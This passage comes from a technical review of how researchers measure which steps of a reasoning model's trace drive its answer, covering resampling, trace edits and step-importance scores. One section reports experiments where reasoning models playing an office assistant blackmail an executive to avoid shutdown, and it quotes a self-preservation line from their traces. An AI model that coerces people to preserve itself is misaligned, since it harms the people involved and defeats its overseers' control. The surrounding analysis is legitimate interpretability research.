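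Unlike KL divergence, advantage shows the direction of a change, and it ignores shifts among other answers, which can inflate the KL score. In the example with 19 and 20, the sentence's advantage is 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24. Du and colleagues prove that we don't need to discard paraphrases if we know how often the model would repeat the step. Dividing the advantage by the probability of writing something else gives the same result as comparing the step with its alternatives. Here, the result is 0.24/0.6 = 0.40, the difference between 80% and 40%. Du and colleagues didn't test the formula in practice because someone still has to decide which sentences count as repeats.

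Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold for this decision at 0.8, the median similarity between original and rewritten sentences in their data. Sentences that differ only in a number can look almost identical to an embedding model, so the filter may discard the rollouts in which the model made a different calculation. They call the estimates unreliable when fewer than ten rollouts remain.

Individual scores are noisy even with many rollouts. With 50 rollouts on each side of a step, a standard test will detect a change in probability 80% of the time only if the change is at least about 28 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point change at the same rate would take about 392 rollouts per side. With 100 rollouts that include the sentence and about 50 that don't, the smallest detectable change is roughly 24 points. A trace has dozens or hundreds of steps, so some will look important by chance.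 When Du and colleagues split their rollouts into halves and tested each step separately, only 10–36% of the steps flagged in one half replicated in the other.

This matters less for the finding about plans, which averages over many sentences. Chance differences still don't cancel out in an average, because KL divergence can't be negative, and they inflate a score most when few rollouts are left. But calculations lose more rollouts to the filter than plans do, so this noise should inflate the scores of calculations more, and it's unlikely to explain why plans score higher.

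### Pooling neighboring steps

To get stable results without more rollouts, Du and colleagues assume that the probability of the final answer stays level for a while and then jumps. An algorithm divides the trace into level stretches and pools the rollouts in each one. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a 10-point jump. The researchers call a step consequential if they can locate a jump at exactly that step and the jump almost certainly exceeds 10 points. Of the steps they found in one half of the rollouts, 97–99% replicated in the other half.

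The method fails when the probability climbs gradually. When simulations spread the climb over five steps, it attributed the whole change to one step 81% of the time. A separate check found signs of gradual climbs in up to 13% of long reasoning traces.

They applied it to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning mode off, and also to the smallest model with reasoning mode on. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of steps in the smallest model with reasoning mode off and about 0.5% with it on.

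In one geometry trace, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in sentences that look almost interchangeable. The first was about misreading the setup, and the probability of the model's final answer didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of one point. The model then found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

For the model with reasoning on, expressions of uncertainty and calculations were most often the consequential steps in correct traces. Uncertainty ranked first on two years of the AIME, and calculation ranked first on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This supports Bogdan and colleagues' findings on doubt and backtracking but not their low ranking of calculations. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two studies divide traces. Bogdan and colleagues score single sentences, whereas a step in the Qwen3 traces runs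 to the next blank line and can contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out.

Du and colleagues also found that reasoning mode raised the share of traces in which the right answer was likely at the first step from 24% to 61%. A rollout from the first step still contains a complete reasoning trace, so a high probability there shows only that the model reliably finds the answer. It doesn't establish their interpretation that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins to respond.

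### Larger models and other kinds of question

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured counterfactual importance in four much larger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of the full R1. The models played an office assistant that could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. For each model, the team collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and again generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

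The pattern found in mathematics didn't carry over. All categories of sentence, including plans, had roughly the same importance. Plans stood out only when the team restricted the comparison to rollouts in which the removed idea never came back in the trace. The task, categories and models all differ from those in the earlier study, so it isn't clear whether model size, training or the kind of decision explains the different result. The evidence for ranking plans above calculations therefore comes mainly from small distilled models doing mathematics.

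A second experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a model can reach an answer without any single decisive sentence. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model chose the hinted option more often as they copied more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual, with no one sentence responsible for it. The word "wait" was also 30% less frequent in traces written with a hint, which suggests that the hint worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

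The result differs when the hint stays in the prompt. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning on, to judge 100 personal disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert's opinion, only 15% did, because the answer was usually certain from the beginning. A search for the decisive sentence would mostly fail in both experiments, because the influence was spread over the whole trace in the earlier one and came from the prompt in this one.

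### Cheaper estimates

At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences requires 14,400 rollouts, too many for routine use. One way to use fewer rollouts per sentence is to pool results from many traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, and continued each trace only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences from different traces into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the effect within each cluster. Sentences describing the candidate's earlier job as more senior, for instance, made the model more likely to answer "no". This method gives good estimates for a type of sentence but can't show which sentence decided the outcome of a particular trace.

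Another option is to let a smaller model write the rollouts. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model estimated the chance of success from a partial trace about as accurately as an 8-billion-parameter one. That may be enough for the method's purpose, which is to rank candidate steps for training. Using a smaller model to interpret another model's trace is riskier, because the rollouts show what the smaller model would do next, and Du and colleagues warn that these probabilities don't necessarily transfer between models.

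*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) also uses forced answers, here to find turning points to examine with rollouts. The method forces an answer at up to 128 line breaks and records the model's probability distribution over the answer's first token. A large Jensen–Shannon divergence between consecutive distributions marks a possible turning point. This divergence is a symmetric relative of KL that stays finite even when an answer has zero probability in one of the distributions. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the method chooses which points to resample from, these measurements add about 1% to the computation.

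The team checked its signals against 16 rollouts per line break in four models, including OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open model trained partly with reinforcement learning. They used each signal to choose ten points, then measured how closely straight lines between those points matched the full curve of success rates. For every model on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the best signal was one of the team's three (the forced answer and two based on activations). The margin was small on GPQA-Diamond, with an average error between 5.94 and 5.99, compared with 6.04 for GPT-5.5 reading the trace. In one AIME trace from the 32-billion-parameter model, the ten points chosen by forced answers captured 3.6 times as much of the movement in the success rate as the ten points where the model's wording was most uncertain.

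This is consistent with the hexadecimal case, where forced answers missed the crucial sentence, because the two tests have different requirements. If the change in the forced answer comes a few sentences after the plan, it is probably close enough to sketch the curve and choose a useful place to resample, even though it identifies the wrong sentence as crucial.

Activation probes need no rollouts once they are trained. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones in five models (GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and three distilled versions of R1). Using only the activations up to the end of the step, the probes were right at least 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, the paper counts a step as important if deleting it stops the model from reaching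 the right answer, which is not the same as changing what the model would write next. Nikankin and colleagues also left out intermediate steps that were hard to classify, which makes the task easier than on a complete trace.

The method that takes the least compute would be to have another model read the trace and point to the decisive steps. On the same task as the probes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60% of the time. Du and colleagues asked models with up to 32 billion parameters to find consequential steps in traces from Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning off. Guessing would score about 0.02 on their scale, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the rollouts are noisy. The best model scored 0.065. Training models for the task raised the score to about 0.3 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, perhaps because the consequential step there is often just the sentence that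 states the answer. On traces that ended correctly, where the consequential step is more likely to be the one where the model solved the problem, the trained models scored no higher than 0.10.

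## Steps that return when removed and edits the model ignores

Deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't always remove the idea in it. In the seating problem, if the sentence "Count the seatings where they do sit together, and subtract" is deleted, the model may write the same plan a few lines later and reach the same answer. Counterfactual importance discards rollouts that begin with a paraphrase of the deleted sentence but keeps those where the idea returns later. An idea the model would have reached anyway can therefore score close to zero even if the answer depends on it.

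Because a removed idea can return, Macar and colleagues measure how hard an idea is to remove and how the answers change when it never comes back.

### Resilience and counterfactual++ importance

A sentence's resilience is the number of times the idea survives an attempt to remove it:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
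3. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median in the team's data), the idea has returned. Add one to the count, move to the place where it reappeared and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing in the continuation is similar enough, or when the count reaches a preset maximum.

Counterfactual++ importance then measures the effect on the answer, using only rollouts in which the idea is absent from the cut to the end. With S for the original sentence:

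importance++(S) = KL[ P(answer | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ P(answer | S kept) ]

Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts reach the right answer when a sentence is kept. When the model rewrites that sentence, 60 rollouts begin with something different. The idea returns later in 45 of them, and 36 of those reach the right answer. It never returns in the other 15, and only 3 of those reach the right answer. Ordinary counterfactual importance uses all 60, of which 65% are right, and comes to about 0.06. The stricter measure uses only the 15 where the idea never returns, of which 20% are right, and comes to about 0.83.

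The stricter measure uses only rollouts in which the removed idea does not return, and these are not a random sample. A rollout that has turned toward a different answer for some other reason is also less likely to state the idea, yet the measure includes the whole difference in the missing sentence's effect. The ideas that return most often have the fewest rollouts left, so their scores are the noisiest.

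### Self-preservation in the blackmail traces

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to the traces in which four large reasoning models, playing an office assistant, resort to blackmail. In the scenario, the assistant reads emails revealing that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some sentences in the traces, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," seem to explain the blackmail.

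These self-preservation sentences were easy to remove. They had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would give a divergence of about 0.002. Inserting statements about survival into traces also hardly changed the blackmail rate.

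Plans, such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair, had a larger effect. This is partly a result of how the effect is measured, because a trace that ends in blackmail almost always contains a plan to blackmail, so the rollouts without one are mostly those where the model did something else. The self-preservation result is more informative, because a trace can easily end in blackmail without mentioning survival.

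The experiment doesn't settle whether a survival motive influences these models. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and point out that their method can't examine the models' internal representations. The emails already announce the shutdown, so a motive could affect the decision without appearing in the trace. The experiment does show that readers of these traces shouldn't assume that the most alarming sentence caused the decision.

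### Handwritten and resampled edits

Researchers can also add an idea to a trace instead of removing one. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit by trying to steer models away from blackmail and, in a related scenario, from whistleblowing. In each trace, they chose the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives.

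The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences themselves or took them from other models' traces or the same model's other traces. For on-policy sentences, they had the model write candidates at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning. Most off-policy edits had effects near zero, while some kinds of on-policy edit eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose positions at random.

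The team also had a language model judge how the reasoning model responded to each insertion in the text right after it. The table gives the share of insertions that drew no visible reaction, including in a third test on competition mathematics.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
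| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, models were about half as likely to ignore a resampled sentence as any other kind. But the judge found a change of plan within the next 128 characters after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the resampled ones, a difference far too small to explain the gap in outcomes. Many handwritten sentences apparently changed the direction of the trace briefly before the model returned to its earlier plan, much as deleted ideas reappear. Measuring only the immediate reaction would miss this.

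A model continues from the text and has no separate record of who wrote it, so a handwritten sentence that matched a resampled one word for word would have the same effect. The difference must therefore come from the wording and how well it fits the context. In one of the team's examples, the model had just suggested that the woman having the affair with the executive might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this," which could go anywhere and doesn't identify what is in doubt. I suspect that much of the advantage of on-policy edits comes from this specificity.

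Models could also be noticing the tampering, but the evidence for this is weak. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models detect edits only modestly well, and about as well in other models' traces as in their own. Even a modest detection rate is hard to interpret, because models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected something (*Sleight of Word Benchmark*, 2026).

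The mathematics column shows the reverse pattern, where the model is least likely to ignore handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a strategic one does. Whatever the reason, we can't assume handwritten edits always understate a step's influence.

This makes older studies that edited reasoning by hand harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a chat assistant's reasoning. When the answer stayed the same, it may not have depended on the reasoning, but the assistant may also have ignored an edit that didn't fit the surrounding text, or corrected the mistake later.

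A large effect can also be misleading. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that corrupting the last third of grade-school arithmetic solutions lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When the researcher removed the line stating the answer but kept the rest of the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the original test had mostly measured where the answer was written. A 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 also often followed a wrong answer line placed after correct reasoning, whereas a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only about 1% of the time.

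### A hint that never appears in the trace

Macar and colleagues avoided artificial text by taking parts of traces the model itself wrote when given a hint and moving them into prompts without the hint. The hints were remarks such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The team used only questions where the hint made the wrong option at least 10 percentage points more likely.

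The transplant removes the hint's direct influence on the model, so the gradual rise in hinted answers must come from the text the hint has already shaped.

A gradual rise makes sense if the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to describe an option or whether to write "wait". Each resulting sentence is reasonable enough that the model doesn't immediately backtrack when it continues without the hint. A test that removed one sentence at a time would give every sentence a low score, even though together they change the answer.

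Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They contrast it with the view that a model adopts the hinted answer first and then invents a justification, and note that hints usually don't change a model's answer. The team chose the 40 traces to illustrate how a successful hint can work, so the traces can't be used to estimate how common this kind of influence is.

The team's résumé experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests something similar for bias. The résumés differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black woman or a White man. The traces almost never mentioned race or gender, but the name changed how often certain kinds of sentence appeared. In a regression, these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. Unlike the transplant, this is a statistical association, so it can't prove that the name affected the decision through these sentences.

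### When models follow an inserted error

Putting a wrong step into a model's written reasoning tests more directly whether the model uses that reasoning. If the model follows the error to a wrong answer, the text affected the outcome. If the answer stays right, the model may have corrected the error in writing or continued as if it weren't there.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took models' correct solutions, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, went on to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the MMLU exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Automatic scoring inflated the last figure. When two people labelled a random sample, the rates were 0%, 15% and 24%, so the order was the same but the rise was smaller.

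The kind of edit mattered much less than the task. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. Among MMLU subjects, which all use the same four-option format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning constrains the answer more when a task is hard for the model. I think this is broadly right, but correct solutions to hard problems may also be fragile, so any disturbance could have caused some of the wrong answers.

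Jia and Mu also tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, which followed errors far less often, at rates of 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the distilled model learned by imitating R1's traces. They also changed steps in the solution the model wrote after its reasoning trace, so if the original trace was still in the context, the model could fall back on a complete and correct version of the argument.

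### Recovery depends on what came before

Reasoning models can be very robust to edits in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models, most of them distilled. They edited each model's own traces at five points, using seven kinds of edit that included paraphrases, random characters, false facts and the opening of an unrelated problem. After nearly every kind of edit, most continuations still reached the right answer. However, the team had selected problems that all the models could solve, so the results provide little evidence about problems that a model can barely solve.

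*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite. They inserted unhelpful text at the start of the trace in distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% relative to its original value. The models were good at recognizing irrelevant reasoning when asked about it, but often continued it when it was in their own trace.

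The two setups differ enough to explain most of this. In the first study, the models had already written at least a tenth of their own solution before the edit, which usually changed only one step. In the second, they had written nothing, and the inserted text could be a complete solution to a different problem or a complete but incorrect solution to the given one. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) falls between them. When given a single wrong first step, most of the models it tested lost 3.7% to 11.4% in accuracy, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none.

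Larger models don't always do better, though. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest distilled model got 1.3 times as many questions right as the largest. The team read 30 of the largest model's failures, and in 28 of them it had carried on with the irrelevant problem. All but one of the 30 contained at least one "aha moment", but the model was rechecking a detail of the wrong problem, which left the larger mistake uncorrected.

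### What expressions of doubt do after an edit

In the traces that von Recum and colleagues left unedited, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the team inserted a false mathematical fact, a 14-billion-parameter distilled model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and continued correctly. But it also wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after the team inserted a valid step from another model. So the model may write "wait" in response to unfamiliar text as well as to errors.

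Paraphrasing the trace so far, with its content intact, had the opposite effect, lowering the share of doubtful sentences in what the model wrote next to about 8%. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the false facts. When the team paraphrased early in the trace, most of the distilled models wrote traces about 60% shorter. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. The paraphrase removed hedging and self-correction, which is consistent with that conclusion, but it also changed the style of the whole trace, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of doubt.

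In a clearer test, on logic problems, the team appended "Wait" after each edit and measured the change in the share of problems for which most continuations were right. The gain was always below one percentage point after an inserted wrong step, but as much as 20.5 points after the opening of an unrelated problem. Yang and colleagues appended "But wait, let me think again" to complete traces that were wrong or misdirected. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to about half its normal level at most. A prompt to reconsider therefore seems to help most when the whole line of reasoning is wrong or misdirected.

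The wording of the inserted step also matters. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted false restatements of multiple-choice options, for example with the labels shifted by one letter. They phrased each one either as an ordinary next step or as backtracking. They counted a response as faithful if the trace openly corrected the false step and kept its original conclusion, or followed the step and changed the conclusion to match.

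A 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model met this standard for moved labels on the GPQA science questions 46% of the time when the step read as ordinary reasoning and 63% when it read as backtracking. The rates were 40% and 69% for QwQ-32B, which has had outcome-based training. Models apparently skip over a restatement more easily when it reads as ordinary reasoning than when it reads as backtracking. A false statement can therefore have more effect when it looks like a correction.

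### Errors that stay in the trace but not in the answer

A model sometimes gives the right final answer even though an error in its trace is never corrected. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces. On GSM8K problems, distilled R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters ended the trace with a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43% on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500.

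Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. It persisted on newly written problems, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. It also persisted when they hid the question from the model. But some of the correction may be written out in the final response, which can contain its own working. Even with the question hidden, a model could take the numbers from the trace and redo the sum in its response. Xiong and colleagues found that distilled models often gave a different answer on GPQA if they had to answer immediately after an altered trace instead of writing an explanation first.

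The effect almost disappears without an inserted error. In ordinary traces, models reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. We would expect this if models recompute the sum, because a model that can add 3 and 4 will get it right the second time but is more likely to repeat its own mistakes. Tests with inserted errors therefore probably overstate how well models recover from their own errors.

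Silent repairs are also hard to count. When Jia and Mu gave a judge model four different sets of instructions, the share of recoveries it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Measuring whether the reasoning model reached a wrong answer is much more reliable than measuring whether it noticed the error.

### Altered conclusions and further training

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when the trace ends with an unsupported statement that a different option is correct. On factual MMLU questions, the distilled 32-billion-parameter R1 model gave the inserted answer 74% of the time when it could write an explanation first. Skywork-OR1, which other developers made by giving that model further outcome-based training, did so 42% of the time, and QwQ-32B only 10%. But on the harder GPQA questions, all three gave it about 15–17% of the time.

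Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found a related pattern with longer insertions. They began the traces of 12 open reasoning models with a plausible argument for a wrong answer. A response passed if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer and the model explained any departure from the argument. About half of the responses passed. Pass rates were lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal questions (70%). The two gpt-oss models often dropped the argument at once without explanation, while Qwen3 and distilled R1 models more often followed it in the trace and then gave a different answer.

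In two model families, adding outcome-based training after fine-tuning on examples lowered the pass rate, from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B and from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B. But the MiMo version trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 59%, the same as its base model. A model also fails the test if it openly rejects the false argument and keeps its original answer, because the argument then has no measured influence. A lower score can therefore mean that a model's answers depend less on its reasoning, or that the model has become better at resisting bad arguments.

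## How many steps can be altered or deleted without changing the answer

Inserting an error shows whether a model follows one chosen step. To estimate how much of a trace the answer depends on, researchers alter or delete steps throughout the trace. Most of these changes have almost no effect on the answer, but the model may still have used the steps that were changed. A trace often reaches the same result in two ways, and a model that used both derivations will keep its answer if it loses either one.

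### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues designed their two-part score, the True-Thinking Score (TTS), to allow for this. Let P(x, c) be the probability of the model's original answer when it has to answer right after a step. Here x is 1 if the step is as the model wrote it and 0 if the team has altered it, and c works the same way for all the earlier steps together. Then:

necessity = P(1, 1) − P(0, 1)

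sufficiency = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)

TTS = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

To alter a step, the team shifts the numbers in it by a random nonzero integer from −3 to 3. If the step has no numbers, they delete it. In the earlier steps, they change only the numbers.

Suppose a model has to count the positive integers below 100 that are divisible by 3, 5 or 7, and its trace contains two derivations:

- A: (33 + 19 + 14) − (6 + 4 + 2) = 54.
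- B: Check: 45 of the 99 numbers are divisible by none of them, and 99 − 45 = 54.

Suppose also that the model answers 54 with a probability of 0.95 if it has at least one intact derivation, and 0.05 otherwise. The four measurements for B are then:

| | B intact | B altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.95 | 0.05 |

B has a necessity of 0, a sufficiency of 0.90 and a score of 0.45. In a forum post about the score, Zhao, Sun and colleagues call this the "or" case, because either derivation is enough. In the "and" case, the answer needs several steps together, so altering any one of them changes the answer.

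A scores 0.90 because the cut comes before B exists. A third derivation would score 0.45, like B, because the second measurement alters all the earlier derivations at once. So the score works for any number of copies, provided that each contains the full result and the model follows it. The second condition often fails. Altering the earlier steps leaves the model with a correct derivation alongside incorrect ones, and if it follows the incorrect ones, the correct one scores close to zero.

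### Scores in open models

On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B are decorative, with scores of 0.005 or less. The share is about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues also scored a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on AIME problems and found that a few steps scored far above the average of about 0.03, with 6.4% above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

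High- and low-scoring steps alternate within a trace, though later steps score higher on average. We would expect later steps to score higher when answers are forced, because they are more likely to contain a result. Most low-scoring steps are calculations, but this may only reflect how many calculations the traces contain.

The AI company Thinking Machines replicated the measurement on 50 MATH-500 problems per model. Its *True-Thinking Score (TTS)* puts the share of decorative steps at 59.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, 55.1% for Qwen3.6-27B and 35.1% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. These figures are close to the original ones and also suggest that the share is lower in larger models.

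However, the replication tracks the probability of the correct answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues track the model's own answer. The three models solved only 58%, 60% and 70% of the problems. When a model got a problem wrong, its steps tended to score near zero, presumably because the correct answer was unlikely whatever the steps contained. Some of the apparent benefit of size therefore probably comes from the largest model solving more problems.

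The two groups disagree more about self-checks. In their forum post, Zhao and colleagues report that 12% of self-checks are decorative in the distilled Qwen model and 21% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Thinking Machines reports 36–57% and attributes the difference mainly to how it divides traces into steps. It starts a new step at words like "wait" and "so", which can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that does the checking. The short announcement will then score low even if the model uses the calculation.

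### Low scores for steps the model may have used

Small random changes to a step don't always change its result. In an example Thinking Machines gives from the divisibility problem above, Qwen3.5-4B wrote (33 + 19 + 14) − (6 + 4 + 2) + 0, and the altered version was (30 + 16 + 17) − (5 + 2 + 0) + −2. Both equal 54. A model that did the sum would give the same answer either way, so the step would seem unused.

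The method is also unreliable for answers that contain no numbers. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples of a decorative check comes from Nemotron3-Nano, which had simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth, whether the earlier steps were intact or altered. But the earlier steps ended in "cot x", which has no number to change, so the altered version still contained the answer. The check could therefore hardly have scored above zero, whether or not the model had used it.

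In another low-scoring example, the model has worked out 20% of 50% of 80 as 8 and starts to verify this by multiplying 0.2 by 0.5 to get 0.1. The check is scored at that point, before the model multiplies by 80 and reaches 8 again. Plans are also scored before the model carries them out. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and may miss some causal pathways. A score near zero is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, and the 0.005 cutoff probably classes some useful steps as decorative.

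### Deleting the lowest-scoring steps

If the scores are informative, deleting low-scoring steps should do less harm than deleting high-scoring ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Nemotron3-Super-120B by ranking the steps in its MATH traces by score, deleting some from the top or bottom, and prompting the model with the rest. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps, but the model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half. This difference may partly reflect which steps contain the answer, since a step that states it will tend to score high.

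The team then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces with half the steps removed, so that it would write shorter traces itself:

| | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| After training | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The method shortened MATH traces from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of about 33%, not the 66% that Zhao and colleagues report. The reduction on GSM8K is 20%. The method still compares well with training the model on concise traces it had written after seeing short examples, which cut MATH traces to a similar length, 496 tokens, but lowered accuracy to 79%.

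### Making a model use or disregard a step

Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's activations on steps it uses with those on steps it doesn't. They subtracted the average activations for steps scoring zero from the average for steps scoring at least 0.9. Adding the resulting direction to a step's activations should make the model use the step, and subtracting it should make the model disregard the step.

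They ran two tests on small models, two of them distilled from R1:

- *Engagement:* The model answers correctly despite an altered step. The team adds the direction to that step and counts how often the answer becomes wrong.
- *Disengagement:* An altered step has made the model's answer wrong. The team subtracts the direction and counts how often the answer becomes right.

The table compares how often the answer changed on problems from the AMC, an American high-school mathematics contest, with how often it changed when using a random direction of the same size.

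| Model | Engagement | Random | Disengagement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.0% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 26.9% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 17.6% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| Nemotron, 1.5B | 35.7% | 4.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

All these figures are for the layer with the largest effect. The direction came from AMC traces but also worked on MATH and AIME, so it isn't specific to one set of problems.

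The engagement results look stronger but are harder to interpret. The test counts any wrong answer, not just the one that follows from the altered numbers, so the push may have only disrupted the calculation. In the Llama model, multiplying the attention to the step by 100 changed the answer more often (24.8%) than pushing along the direction did. Disruption is less likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one, but pushing along random directions did that surprisingly often too. In the Nemotron model, the direction beat a random one by only 9 percentage points.

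Another experiment looked at decorative self-checks in cases where the model ignored a correct check and followed altered earlier steps to a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check restored the right answer in up to about 51% of cases, so at least some decorative checks contain useful information that the model doesn't use.

The steering results also support using both parts of the score. In a separate comparison on MATH, a direction based on the full score changed 38% of answers in one test and 62.5% in the other, while a direction based on necessity alone changed 10% and 41.6%.

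### Why deleting one step at a time says little

Many deletion studies measure only whether a step is necessary for the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, also tested whether each step was sufficient. They asked 16 models to explain their answers step by step, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how often the answer changed. They also showed the model each sentence alone and measured how often the answer stayed the same. The explanations were visible and written on request, unlike the hidden traces of reasoning models.

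When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer 0.1% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to produce the same answer 98.2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative, but reasoning that repeats the same point in several sentences would give the same result. For a review that reads "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that each pointed to a negative verdict.

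Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so the answer should change at most 1/k of the time. A rate of 0.1% would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. The argument fails because disrupting a route need not change the answer. If each route is sufficient, two are enough to reduce the rate to zero, as with derivations A and B.

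The review is another source of redundancy, since it stayed in the prompt in both tests. GPT-5.4 could have read the review and ignored the explanation, which seems quite likely for such an easy task. The test can't show whether the model ignored the explanation or used one that repeated itself. Du and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in resampling, where a step may have no effect because the answer was already certain or because the step contained nothing useful.

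High measured dependence can also come from scoring errors. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88.3% of deletions and reached the same answer from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this as genuine reasoning, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing should have matched about half the time. More likely, the scoring program found no answer in many of the responses. Basu and Chakraborty had already found a similar fault on a news-classification task, where correcting the program lowered Claude Opus's rate of changed answers from 73% to 3.5%.

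### Deleting many steps together

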